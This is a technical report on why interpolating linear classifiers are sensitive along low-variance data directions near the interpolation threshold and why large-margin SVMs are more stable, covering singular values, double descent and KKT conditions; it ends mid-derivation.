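# Why interpolating classifiers are sensitive along low-variance data directions, and why large-margin classifiers are more stable

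## Linear classifiers, low-variance directions and two kinds of perturbation

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a set of medical measurements, to one of several classes. Researchers fit it to training points whose classes they already know, then apply it to new inputs. A classifier interpolates its training data if it reproduces every training label, including mistaken ones. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) points to evidence that large neural networks and other interpolating models can predict well on new data, although statisticians long considered interpolation a sign of trouble.

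A classifier that predicts well on ordinary inputs can still be fragile in a particular way. Most data sets vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Moving a training point slightly along a low-variance direction can change an interpolating classifier disproportionately. The effect is strongest when the number of training points is close to the number of parameters, meaning the numbers that the fitting procedure adjusts, and much weaker when there are far more or far fewer points. Large-margin classifiers, which keep the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the training points, are often more stable. All of this happens even in linear classifiers, where a reader can check every quantity by hand.

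### The boundary and the distance to it

A linear classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, and computes the score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by its weight in w, and b is an offset. It assigns class +1 if the score is positive and class -1 if it is negative. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, trace the idea to R. A. Fisher, who showed in 1936 that the best boundary between two normally distributed classes is linear if the classes share a covariance matrix. Fisher also recommended linear boundaries in other cases, because a quadratic boundary has too many parameters to estimate reliably from few observations.

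How far is a point from the boundary? Adams, in *Classifying by Maximizing the Margin*, gives the short derivation. Any two points on the boundary have the same score, so w is perpendicular to the difference between them, and hence to the boundary itself. An input x is therefore its nearest boundary point plus a step of some length r along w. Taking the dot product of this sum with w gives w·x = -b + r||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w. The distance is then

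|w·x + b| / ||w||.

A point with score +1 or -1 lies at distance 1/||w|| from the boundary, so such points are closer to the boundary when the weight vector is longer. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

### Variance along a direction

Suppose a data set records people's height and arm span. The two numbers are nearly equal for most people, so the points form a long thin cloud. The data vary a lot along the cloud's length but little across it, in the direction "height minus arm span". For any vector v of length one, the variance in that direction is the variance of x·v over the training points x.

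The singular value decomposition writes the data matrix X, whose rows are the n training points, as a product of three simpler matrices. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) describes these as a rotation (possibly with a reflection), a scaling along the axes, and another rotation. The decomposition gives a set of perpendicular directions in input space, called the right singular vectors, and a singular value for each, which measures how far the data extend in that direction. If the analyst first subtracts the mean from every point, the variance along a right singular vector is its singular value squared, divided by n.

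A low-variance direction is a right singular vector whose singular value is small but not zero. If the singular value is exactly zero, the training data contain no information about that direction, and the shortest weight vector that fits the data puts no weight on it. Sensitivity arises only if the data vary at least a little along the direction, enough for the fitting procedure to use.

Centring is appropriate when the classifier has an offset b. If the boundary must pass through the origin, the uncentred matrix should be used instead, and "variance" then loosely means spread about the origin. Schaeffer and colleagues use the word this way and acknowledge that it is loose.

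### Interpolators and support vector machines

Many weight vectors may fit the same training labels, so a fitting procedure needs some way to choose. With labels yᵢ equal to +1 or -1 and no offset, the minimum-norm interpolator is the solution of

minimise ||w|| subject to w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i.

One reason to choose the shortest vector is that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, converges to it whenever an exact fit is possible. If there are too many points to fit exactly, the same procedure converges to the ordinary least squares solution, which minimises the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the label minus the score.

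The hard-margin support vector machine, or SVM, separates all the training points with the largest possible margin. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves the boundary where it was, so one may fix the scale by giving the nearest training points a score of exactly 1 in the correct direction. The margin is then 1/||w||, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest weight vector:

minimise ½||w||² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

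Without the offset, this problem differs from the interpolator's only in having an inequality constraint instead of an equality. The SVM can therefore leave a point deep inside its own class with a score of 5, while the interpolator has to choose weights that bring that score down to exactly 1. The support vectors are the training points whose constraints determine the SVM solution. They are the points with non-zero coefficients when w is written as a combination of training points.

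Real data often allow no separating hyperplane at all. Cortes and Vapnik introduced the soft margin for that case. Its usual modern form is the one in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the manual of a widely used software library:

minimise ½||w||² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 - ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Each ξᵢ is the amount by which a point falls short of its required score, and C is the penalty per unit of shortfall. A high C gives a classifier close to the hard-margin support vector machine, and lowering C gives a shorter weight vector with more violations. Regularisation, which means any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions, therefore gets stronger as C decreases.

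### Three regimes

Let p be the number of fitted parameters, which for a linear classifier without offset is the number of input coordinates. The interpolation threshold is where a model can just fit every training label exactly. For least squares on generic data, this happens when the number of training points n equals p. A classifier that only has to put each point on the correct side of its boundary can sometimes do so for many more than p points. The big-data regime has n much larger than p, the interpolation regime has n close to p, and the small-data regime has n much smaller than p.

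Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the three cases by fitting curves instead of classifiers. They fit samples from the function 2x + cos(25x) using between 1 and 200 polynomial terms. With few terms, the curve is too simple to follow the cosine, but it also depends little on which points were sampled. As the number of terms nears the number of points, the curve passes through every point but swings wildly in between, and a different sample would produce different swings. With far more terms than points, infinitely many curves pass through all the data, and the one with the smallest norm swings less. As terms are added, test error therefore falls, rises to a peak near n = p, and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak occurs there because that is where the smallest non-zero singular value tends to be lowest.

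*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses "modern interpolating regime" for the second fall in test error, where models have more parameters than they need for an exact fit. This report calls much of that range the small-data regime, because the models interpolate but n is well below p.

### Changing the training data and changing the input

Data can be perturbed before or after a classifier is fitted. In a training perturbation, one or more training points are moved slightly and the classifier is refitted, which may move its boundary. In a test perturbation, a new input is moved slightly after the classifier is fitted, so the boundary stays fixed but the input may cross it. A test perturbation is adversarial if someone chooses it to change the predicted label.

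A test perturbation moves an input x by a small vector δ, which changes the score by w·δ. The shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to w and has length |w·x + b| / ||w||, so the fitting procedure affects this distance only through the w and b it produces. The effect of a training perturbation depends on how the procedure changes w when the training data change. A rule chosen without looking at any data is unaffected by training perturbations, but its boundary may still lie very close to the inputs it has to classify, in which case small test perturbations can change its predictions.

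In computer security, the corresponding attacks are called evasion (tampering with inputs to a finished system) and poisoning (tampering with training data). Both appear in the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, which, according to the OECD's summary, sorts attacks partly by their stage in the machine-learning life cycle.

Imperceptible changes to training images can flip a classifier's prediction on an unaltered test image. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) demonstrates this kind of poisoning on an image classifier with 1,800 training images that labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, the researchers altered a few training images, retrained the classifier, and checked whether its prediction on that test image had flipped. Altering two training images was enough in 77% of cases, and altering ten was enough in all but one.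 In pixels, the alterations were less than 1% of the average distance from a training image to the centre of its class, but in the network's last layer of features they were about as large as the average distance measured there.

The method used in that experiment estimates the effect of a training point without refitting the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the influence of a training point on the loss at a test point as minus the product of the test point's gradient, the inverse of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss), and the training point's gradient. For least squares, the Hessian is XᵀX up to a constant, so its inverse is largest along low-variance directions. The estimate is first-order, so it can fail when refitting would change the parameters a lot.

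*Double Descent Demystified*, the ICLR Blogposts version of Schaeffer and colleagues' tutorial, shows that in linear regression, moving test inputs along a low-variance direction, the right singular vector with the smallest non-zero singular value, also raises test error steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues also built poisoned training sets by manipulating the part of the targets that no linear model can fit. This left training error unchanged but increased test error by one to three orders of magnitude.

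### An example with two points

Two training points in the plane are enough to produce the whole effect. The calculations are original to this reference and use only the definitions above. Point A = (1, 0.01) has label +1, point B = (-2, 0.01) has label -1, and the boundary must pass through the origin, so n = p = 2. The horizontal coordinate clearly separates the classes. The vertical coordinate is nonzero but the same for both points, so it carries no information about the label. The singular values of the data matrix are about 2.24 and 0.013, and the smaller one corresponds to an almost exactly vertical direction.

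The interpolator must satisfy w₁ + 0.01w₂ = 1 and -2w₁ + 0.01w₂ = -1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₁ ≈ 0.67, and then w₂ ≈ 33.3, so nearly all the weight is on the uninformative coordinate. Horizontal weight alone cannot fit both labels, because B lies twice as far out as A and would get a score twice as large in magnitude. The vertical coordinate has to make up the difference, and since its value is only 0.01, its weight must be large.

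If we now move A down by 0.02, to (1, -0.01), and fit again, the equations become w₁ - 0.01w₂ = 1 and -2w₁ + 0.01w₂ = -1, with the solution w = (0, -100). The weight vector has turned by about 179 degrees. The boundary has hardly moved, from nearly horizontal to horizontal, but the labels on its two sides have swapped, so almost every input in the plane gets the opposite label. For instance, the score of the point (3, 1) has changed from about 35 to -100.

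The hard-margin SVM on the same two points is determined by A alone. Its weight vector is about (1, 0.01), which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of about -2. The margin constraint allows this because it only requires B's score to be at most -1. After the move, the weight vector is about (1, -0.01).

| Fitted classifier | w before the move | w after the move | Turn | Distance of A from the boundary, before |
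|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolator, A and B | (0.67, 33.3) | (0, -100) | about 179° | 0.03 |
| Hard-margin SVM, A and B | (1, 0.01) | (1, -0.01) | about 1.1° | 1.0 |
| Minimum-norm interpolator, A alone | (1, 0.01) | (1, -0.01) | about 1.1° | 1.0 |

If A sits at (1, t), the interpolator's vertical weight is 1/(0.01 + 2t). As t falls from 0.01 towards -0.005, this weight grows without limit. At t = -0.005 no interpolator exists, because B equals -2 times A, so a score of 1 for A forces a score of -2 for B. Just below t = -0.005, the weight is large and negative. A first-order estimate made at the starting position misses this and predicts a vertical weight of about 78 after the move, when the true value is -100.

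The same displacement of 0.02 has a much smaller effect as a test perturbation. The original interpolator, w = (0.67, 33.3), gives the input (1, -0.01) a score of about 0.33, down from 1, so the label stays +1. A displacement of just over 0.03 changes the label. Changing the SVM's label takes a displacement of about 1.0, more than thirty times as far. In this example the interpolator is less stable than the SVM by both measures, but one is the rotation of the weight vector and the other is the distance to a fixed boundary.

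The classifier turns much less in the small-data regime. If we remove B, so that n = 1 and p = 2, the minimum-norm interpolator is A divided by its squared length, about (1, 0.01), and moving A turns it by 1.1 degrees. The vertical weight stays small because there is no second label to fit.

Suppose there are n data points, with n large, and their vertical coordinate has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01 and is uncorrelated with the horizontal coordinate. To find the vertical weight, ordinary least squares divides by the sum of squared vertical coordinates, which is about 0.0001n. Moving one point vertically by 0.02 changes the numerator by about 0.02r, where r is that point's residual, provided the vertical weight is not large. The weight therefore changes by about 200r/n. With r = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the change is 0.01, compared with 133 in the two-point case. With n = 100, the change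 is 1, which shifts the score of a typical input by only 0.01 but could still rotate a weight vector of ordinary length by tens of degrees. So n must be very large before the direction of w is stable. Dividing by n also reduces only the effect of changing a single point. If someone shifts every point up or down according to the sign of its residual, the effects add up and more data does not help.

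The SVM's advantage in the example depends on the units. SVMs are not scale invariant, and scikit-learn's manual recommends rescaling every coordinate to a comparable range before fitting. Multiplying the vertical coordinate by 100 changes the points to (1, 1) and (-2, 1). Both are now support vectors, and the SVM and the interpolator have the same weight vector, (0.67, 0.33). The move of A is now 2 units long and turns the SVM by about 72 degrees, but this is a large move, since A is only 1.4 units from the origin. Algebra alone cannot determine which units are natural, because that depends on the data and the likely disturbances.

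### Four explanations and three disputes

Researchers explain sensitivity and stability in four main ways. The first is that the data are nearly singular when n is close to p, so fitting them exactly involves dividing by very small singular values. The second is that a large margin keeps the boundary far from every training point, so small changes to a point don't move it across. The third is that too little regularisation lets the boundary tilt towards low-variance directions with almost no increase in training error. The fourth is that low-variance directions sometimes carry real signal, and in that case an accurate classifier has to use them and will be somewhat sensitive to changes along them.

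Three points remain in dispute. The first is how far SVMs differ from interpolators, because Muthukumar and colleagues prove that with enough surplus parameters every training point becomes a support vector and the two solutions coincide. The second is whether adding parameters beyond the threshold removes the sensitivity, since lower average test error does not guarantee a greater distance between inputs and the boundary. The third is whether the linear results hold for neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that the double-descent peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, possibly because of early stopping and the way such networks are usually trained.

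## The view that sensitivity comes from near-singular data at the interpolation threshold

A data matrix is nearly singular if one of its singular values is close to zero but not zero. Least squares divides by that value, which magnifies errors in the labels.

### The error term

Let w* be the weight vector with the lowest squared error on new data. Schaeffer and colleagues write the training labels as y = Xw* + E, where E contains the errors of w* on the training points. This equation assumes nothing about E, which may be noise, a pattern that no linear rule can express, or the effect of a missing coordinate. For a classifier, E is almost never zero, because the labels are +1 and -1 while a linear score varies continuously. Even a rule that classifies every point correctly usually leaves a gap between score and label.

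If the non-zero singular values number as many as they can, the fitted weights are w = X⁺y. The pseudoinverse X⁺ equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ for n at or above p, and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ for n at or below p. With more points than parameters, substituting the labels gives w = w* + X⁺E, so the score of a test input misses the ideal score by x_test·X⁺E. The singular value decomposition splits this miss into one term per direction:

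Σ_r (1/σ_r)(x_test·v_r)(u_r·E).

Here σ_r is a non-zero singular value and v_r is its right singular vector. The left singular vector u_r contains each training point's coordinate along v_r, with the whole vector rescaled to unit norm.

With fewer points than parameters, the same sum appears, plus a second term, x_test·(X⁺X - I)w*. The matrix X⁺X projects an input onto the span of the training points, so this term measures the error that arises because n points span at most n directions. Schaeffer and colleagues identify this term as the bias, and only the sum becomes very large at the threshold.

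The factor 1/σ_r is large if the training points barely vary along v_r. The factor x_test·v_r is how far the test input extends along v_r. The factor u_r·E is large if the errors line up with the points' small coordinates along v_r, and the fit then accounts for the errors by putting weight on v_r. If u_r·E is 0.5, the fitted weight along v_r is off by 0.025 when σ_r = 20 and by about 17 when σ_r = 0.03. In the second case, the score of any test input whose coordinate along v_r is 1 is also off by about 17.

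### Removing one factor at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this account on three real data sets (California Housing, Diabetes, and World Health Organization life expectancy) and a synthetic one, in which one model generates the targets that another has to learn. On all four, the test error of ordinary linear regression spikes when the number of training points reaches the number of coordinates.

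They then removed each factor separately. To remove small singular values, they set every value below a cutoff to zero, trying a range of cutoffs. To limit x_test·v_r, they projected the test inputs onto the leading singular directions. To remove E, they fitted a linear model to the entire data set, replaced the targets with that model's predictions, and reran the experiment. Each intervention shrank or eliminated the spike. The last one left the data matrix as close to singular as before, so a tiny singular value does not increase test error unless there is some error in E for it to magnify.

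The adversarial test points and altered training sets described earlier each enlarge one factor. Pushing a test input along the direction with the smallest non-zero singular value enlarges x_test·v_r. Shifting the errors E along the matching left singular vector enlarges u_r·E. This shift leaves training error unchanged because a linear model can produce that vector exactly as a pattern of scores, so the weights change to fit the whole shift and the residuals stay the same. The error term grows in proportion to E, so the rise in test error depends on how far Schaeffer and colleagues moved the targets, which they do not report.

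These experiments measure squared error in regression, but a classifier uses only the sign of the score. If a weight vector grows tenfold without changing direction, squared error gets much worse but no predicted label changes. The experiments also alter the targets, whereas a training perturbation moves the points and keeps their labels.

### How the weights change when training points move

Suppose the data matrix changes from X to X + dX and the labels stay the same. For n at or above p, the fitted weights satisfy XᵀXw = Xᵀy. Differentiating both sides gives

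dXᵀXw + XᵀdX w + XᵀX dw = dXᵀy,

and solving for dw gives

dw = -X⁺dX w + (XᵀX)⁻¹dXᵀr,

where r = y - Xw holds the residuals. For n at or below p, differentiating w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y in the same way gives

dw = -X⁺dX w + (I - X⁺X)dXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

At n = p the residuals are zero and X⁺X is the identity, so both formulas reduce to dw = -X⁻¹dX w.

The term that the formulas share, -X⁺dX w, is the earlier error term, the sum over singular values, with -dX w in place of E. Moving the points changes their scores under the old weights by dX w, while their labels stay the same. The refit has to cancel this difference, exactly as if the points had stayed fixed and the labels had changed by -dX w.

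When n is below p, the remaining term comes from movement out of the span of the original points. The minimum-norm interpolator always lies in the span of the training points, so it tilts when the span tilts. When n is above p, the remaining term comes from the residuals, and it produced the 200r/n in the earlier calculation with many points.

How large can these changes be? Let ||dX|| be the largest factor by which dX can stretch a vector. The largest stretch of X⁺ is 1/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest non-zero singular value. For n at or below p, (XXᵀ)⁻¹y is no longer than ||w||/σ_min, and the two terms of dw are perpendicular, so to first order

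||dw|| / ||w|| ≤ √2 ||dX|| / σ_min.

For n above p, the bound is ||dX||/σ_min plus a residual term, ||dX|| ||r|| / (σ_min² ||w||). Just above the threshold, the residuals are small and ||w|| is typically large, which limits the residual term despite its 1/σ_min² factor.

These bounds cover any change in w, but a boundary through the origin moves only if w changes direction. If every training point moves outwards by 1%, then dX = 0.01X and both formulas give dw = -0.01w, so the weight vector gets shorter but the boundary doesn't move. Only the part of dw perpendicular to w turns the boundary, and the angle in radians is about the length of that part divided by ||w||.

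The distinction matters at the threshold. If one singular value is far smaller than the rest, w already points mostly along the corresponding direction v_min, and the magnified change points along v_min too. The change therefore mostly stretches or shrinks w, or reverses it if the change is large enough. This reversal is how the two-point interpolator swapped its labels while its boundary line barely moved. Tilting the boundary a long way requires something more, such as a second small singular value, which lets w rotate between two poorly determined directions. Random data with n close to p usually have several small singular values, so large tilts do happen.

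The effect is easier to see when only one training point moves. For n ≤ p, each column of X⁺ is the shortest weight vector that gives one training point a score of 1 and all the others a score of 0. This vector is a multiple of the part of that point perpendicular to the span of the others. If that part has length d, the column has length 1/d, and moving the point by a distance δ changes w by at most δ/d times the length of w. The most influential points are therefore those that are nearly linear combinations of the others.

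### Why the smallest singular value is lowest near n = p

Schaeffer and colleagues start their explanation with a single training point. One point varies in one direction, and its singular value is its length. A second point usually overlaps with the first, so only the part of it orthogonal to the first adds variance in a new direction. As the number of points grows, the part of each new point that lies outside the directions already covered tends to shrink. After p - 1 points, only one dimension is left, and the next point is unlikely to extend far along it, so the smallest singular value is likely to be small. Further points can only add variance in existing directions, so the smallest singular value grows again.

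McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, proves without any assumption about how the data arise that adding a parameter, and so a column to the matrix, never raises the smallest singular value σ_min while p < n and never lowers it once p ≥ n. Because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, the same rule holds, with n and p swapped, for adding training points while p stays fixed. Along any such sequence, 1/σ_min therefore reaches its maximum at n = p, though it may be equally high elsewhere.

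If the entries of X are independent standard Gaussians, the smallest non-zero singular value is about |√p - √n|. This follows from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. At n = p this estimate is zero, but the true value is of order 1/√p.

The table applies this to p = 1000, where a typical training point has length √1000, or about 32. The last column uses the formulas above to estimate, to first order, how far w can turn if one typical training point moves by 1% of its length in the worst direction.

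| Training points n | Smallest non-zero singular value | Typical distance from a point to the span of the others | Largest turn of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.6 | 30 | 0.6° |
| 900 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.8° |
| 1000 | about 0.03 | 0.7 | about 27° |
| 4000 | 31.6 | 0 | about 0.2° |

With 100 points, the singular values run from about 21.6 to 41.6, so none of the directions the fit uses is poorly determined. The other 900 directions get no weight. With 4,000 points, the values run from about 32 to 95, because thousands of points contribute to the variance measured along each direction. Each point's distance to the span of the others is then zero, because the others already span the whole space, but no point has much influence because the fit averages over so many. With 1,000 points, the largest singular value is about 63 and the smallest is about 2,000 times smaller.

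More data do not help if all n points move together, as in the earlier calculation, because ||dX|| can then grow like √n, as σ_min does.

The distances in the table come from a proof in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020). The squared distance from a point to the span of the others is the reciprocal of the corresponding diagonal entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. For Gaussian data with n at or below p, they show that this reciprocal follows a chi-squared distribution with p - n + 1 degrees of freedom, and they use the result to calculate expected test error exactly. In one of their examples, the target depends on 100 variables with a total squared weight of 1 and noise of variance 0.04, and the model receives 40 training points and a random selection of p variables. Their formula gives an expected squared error of 1.04 with no variables, 25.7 with 38, 25.4 with 42,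 and 0.67 with all 100. For p from 39 to 41, the expected error is infinite because training sets with extremely small singular values are common enough to make the average diverge, even if every individual fit has finite error.

Real data rarely vary equally in every direction, so the peak can be much higher or much lower than the Gaussian estimate suggests. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) samples the smooth function tanh(10x) at 51 equally spaced points from -1 to 1 and fits polynomials of increasing degree. At degree 50, the polynomial has 51 coefficients and passes through every point, but its largest error between points exceeds 10 million. Rounding does not cause this error. From degree 50 to 58, the error falls because the fitting procedure discards negligible singular values and picks a solution with a small norm.

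McKelvey's simulations fit sums of complex waves to 10 noisy samples, using up to 30 frequencies, and test the fit halfway between the samples. When he adds frequencies from lowest to highest, the first ten waves look much alike at the sample points, and test error peaks at 10 parameters. When he starts with ten frequencies whose waves are perpendicular at those points, all the singular values are equal, and for targets built from low frequencies the models do about as well with noise as without it. Both versions reach n = p at 10 parameters, so having as many parameters as points is harmless in itself, and the damage comes from the near-singular matrix that usually accompanies it.

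### The geometry of reconstructed inputs

Rocks and Mehta (2021), in *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations*, describe the same instability in terms of the inputs. A least squares model that predicts a label also implicitly reconstructs the input x as x̂. The predicted label is x̂·w* plus contributions from noise and nonlinearity. In ordinary linear regression, x̂ is the projection of x onto the span of the training points, so any part of x outside that span is lost.

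If the model first passes each input through a fixed layer of random weights and then fits a linear rule to that layer's outputs, two subspaces now matter. One contains the input directions that the random layer can express, and the other contains the directions that the training points span. We get x̂ by projecting x perpendicularly onto the expressible subspace, then moving at a right angle to that subspace until we reach the span of the training points. If corresponding directions in the two subspaces meet at an angle θ, this second step stretches the vector by a factor of 1/cos θ, which is 2 at 60 degrees and about 57 at 89 degrees.

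In simulations with 512 training points and a nonlinear random layer, Rocks and Mehta found that the angle for the largest stretch approaches 90 degrees at the interpolation threshold and is smaller on either side. This explains why the error peak can appear even with noiseless labels and a linear target. The parts of the input that the random layer fails to express act as E. The angle doesn't explain the sensitivity of a plain linear classifier, for which the projection is orthogonal, every angle is zero, and all the magnification comes from the sum over 1/σ_r.

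Rocks and Mehta also use the reconstruction to sort test perturbations. A perturbation that leaves x̂ unchanged lies in an invariant direction, and they call a direction adversarial if it is perpendicular to all the invariant ones. For a minimum-norm interpolator on plain inputs, a direction is invariant if it is perpendicular to every training point. With n = 100 and p = 1000, there are 900 independent invariant directions, and moving a test input along any of them does not change its score.

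They tested the idea on one data point with 200 random perturbations of each kind. Perturbations in adversarial directions changed the predicted label roughly in step with the true label. Perturbations in invariant directions also changed the true label, but on average the predicted label did not change with it. "Adversarial" is therefore a loose term for the first kind of direction, since a good model should respond to many of the movements along them. Having many invariant directions also doesn't guarantee that a point is far from the boundary, because the shortest path to the boundary runs along w, which is never invariant.

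### Early evidence from classifiers

Researchers knew about the peak at n = p in classifiers long before Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal introduced the term "double descent" in 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and co-workers trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and plotted their error against the number of training points. A year later, Opper and co-workers proved for certain settings that the same method improves as soon as n/p moves away from 1, in the limit of infinitely many features.

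Pattern-recognition researchers knew the method as the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant. It extends Fisher's classifier to cases with too few points to invert the covariance matrix, and is equivalent to minimum-norm regression on the class labels. Raudys and Duin analysed its error in 1998, and in 2000 Duin published curves on real data that closely resemble the modern ones. In a worked example with artificial classes on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, the Fisher discriminant's error peaks at 50 features, where there are as many objects as features.

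*Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features* describes the same curve for a growing training set and proposes adding features that contain only noise as a remedy. Loog and colleagues report that Skurichina and Duin showed in 1998 that random extra features can improve the pseudo-Fisher classifier at n = p. McKelvey's theorem helps explain this, because at n = p an additional column can raise the smallest singular value but cannot lower it, whatever the column contains.

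These results supply evidence missing from the regression experiments. The length of a classifier's weight vector w does not affect the predicted labels, so when the error rate peaks, the direction of w must be wrong, not only its length.

In the early experiments of Duin and of Skurichina and Duin, the linear SVM showed no peak in error and improved steadily. Analytic results from the same period reach the same conclusion for the perceptron of maximal stability, a close relative of the SVM. The data matrix was just as close to singular for the SVM as for the pseudo-Fisher classifier, so near-singular data harm only procedures that are required to match every label along every direction. The SVM has its own critical point, where the classes stop being separable, but that point need not fall at n = p. In the 37steps example, every classifier, including the SVM, eventually gets worse as nearly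 uninformative features are added, and the SVM does worse than choosing the class with the nearer mean.

### Does the peak depend on how one counts parameters?

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued that the second descent results from what researchers plot on the horizontal axis. In one well-known experiment with decision trees, the parameter count first grows because a single tree gets more leaves. Once the tree can grow no further, the count grows because the experimenters average over more trees. Test error starts to fall again exactly where they switch from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

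They find two ways of adding parameters to linear regression. They prove that when p exceeds n, the minimum-norm solution is the same as using the inputs alone to find the n directions along which the training data vary, then fitting ordinary least squares to those directions. Features beyond n therefore do not increase the number of fitted coefficients and only make the set of directions richer.

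Curth and colleagues then varied the two quantities separately, using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Error followed the traditional U-shaped curve when they increased only the number of fitted directions, and it kept falling when they increased only the number of extra features. They could place the peak at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 parameters instead of 10,000, and they produced several peaks by alternating between the two kinds of growth. Some of the models that showed a second descent never interpolated their training data.

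As an alternative to the raw count, they propose an effective number of parameters, which they measure on test inputs. A least squares prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the effective number is n times the average squared length of that list of weights. Plotted against it, the error curves fold back into a U shape. For an input x, the squared length works out as

Σ_r (x·v_r)² / σ_r²,

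which consists of the squares of two of the three factors in Schaeffer and colleagues' error term. McKelvey's formula for the variance of a prediction contains the same sum, multiplied by the noise variance. The effective number of parameters is therefore large where the data are nearly singular along directions in which test inputs vary.

So the objection leaves the mechanism intact. Curth and colleagues call their work complementary to research on the conditioning of the data matrix, and they find that extra features improve the conditioning. They do undermine the use of n = p as a universal warning sign, particularly for models such as forests, where it is unclear what p should count. The difficulty is smaller for a linear classifier with a fixed set of inputs. The peak still appears in Vallet's early curves and Schaeffer and colleagues' regressions, which hold the number of coordinates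 fixed and change only the number of training points.

### When the peak disappears

Ridge regression removes the peak by adding a penalty λ||w||² to the squared error. McKelvey shows that this replaces each factor 1/σ_r with σ_r/(σ_r² + λ), which can never exceed 1/(2√λ). With λ = 1, a singular value of 0.03 multiplies errors by 0.03 instead of 33, while the factor for a singular value of 21.6 barely changes. The fitted model no longer interpolates, because it doesn't match the labels exactly along the directions where doing so required the largest weights. Belkin and colleagues cite a result by Hastie and co-workers that with the best choice of λ, the test-error curve no longer has a double-descent shape.

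The peak also disappears when a linear rule can reproduce the labels exactly, because E is then zero, but the classifier remains just as sensitive to small movements of its training points. The labels would meet this condition if, for example, one input coordinate were always exactly +1 for one class and -1 for the other. At n = p, the fit would then recover w* however small the smallest singular value σ_min was. But moving the training points while keeping their labels would still change the weights by -X⁻¹dX w*, with the full factor of 1/σ_min. Most of that change would turn the boundary instead of stretching the weight vector, because w* would have no particular tendency to point along v_min.

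## The view that a large margin makes a classifier stable: support vector machines

The linear SVM showed no error peak at n = p. Unlike an interpolator, it can leave a training point's score anywhere beyond +1 or -1. The conditions that an SVM solution satisfies determine how much stability this freedom brings.

### The optimality conditions

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions characterise the solution of a minimisation problem with constraints. Each constraint gets a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0, and the multipliers enter a single function, the Lagrangian:

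½||w||² - Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) - 1].

Setting its derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives the first two conditions below. The third is complementary slackness, which allows a positive multiplier only where the constraint holds with equality. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, write them as

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0,

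αᵢ = 0 or yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 1 for every i.

The problem is convex, so any w and b that meet these conditions and the original constraints are optimal.

The weight vector is therefore a weighted sum of training points, and only the support vectors, those with αᵢ > 0, contribute to it. The second condition says that the two classes have equal total coefficients. Taking the dot product of w with itself and using all three conditions gives

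||w||² = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = Σ αᵢ.

Since the margin γ equals 1/||w||, the coefficients add up to 1/γ², half of it in each class. A wide margin means small coefficients.

### Two exact guarantees

Suppose a point that is not a support vector moves, but its score under the old classifier stays at 1 or more in the correct direction. The old w, b and multipliers still satisfy every optimality condition, because the moved point has coefficient zero and its constraint still holds. The old solution is therefore still optimal, and since the hard-margin SVM has only one solution, refitting changes nothing. The point can move a long way in any direction as long as it stays on the correct side of the margin, whereas an interpolator has no region in which a training point can move without changing the fit.

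The other guarantee concerns perturbations at test time. Every training point lies at least γ from the boundary, so perturbing it by less than γ cannot change its predicted label. Any linear classifier that separates the training data has the same guarantee with its own margin in place of γ. The hard-margin SVM has the largest margin, so it has the strongest guarantee of this kind.

The first guarantee is weak if nearly every training point is a support vector, which can happen when the model has many more parameters than training points.

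### How far the boundary can turn when support vectors move

The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Dividing the KKT formula for w by the total coefficient of one class, 1/(2γ²), turns it into a difference of two such averages:

2γ²w = c₊ - c₋.

Here c₊ lies in the hull of the positive class and c₋ in the hull of the negative class. The difference d = c₊ − c₋ has length 2γ² × 1/γ = 2γ. No point of one hull is closer than this to a point of the other, because every point of the positive hull scores at least 1, every point of the negative hull scores at most -1, and changing the score by 2 takes a distance of at least 2/||w|| = 2γ. So d is the shortest vector from the negative hull to the positive one, and the SVM's weight vector points along it. Carmichael and Marron cite earlier work for this equivalence.

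Suppose every training point moves by at most ε. Let d' be the shortest vector between the new hulls, and let r and r' be the lengths of d and d'. We derive the bound in four steps.

1. A weighted average of points moves by at most ε, so the difference between an average from each class moves by at most 2ε. The vector d therefore has a counterpart between the new hulls that is no longer than r + 2ε, and the shortest new vector satisfies r' ≤ r + 2ε.

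2. In the same way, d' has a counterpart e between the old hulls with ||e - d'|| ≤ 2ε.

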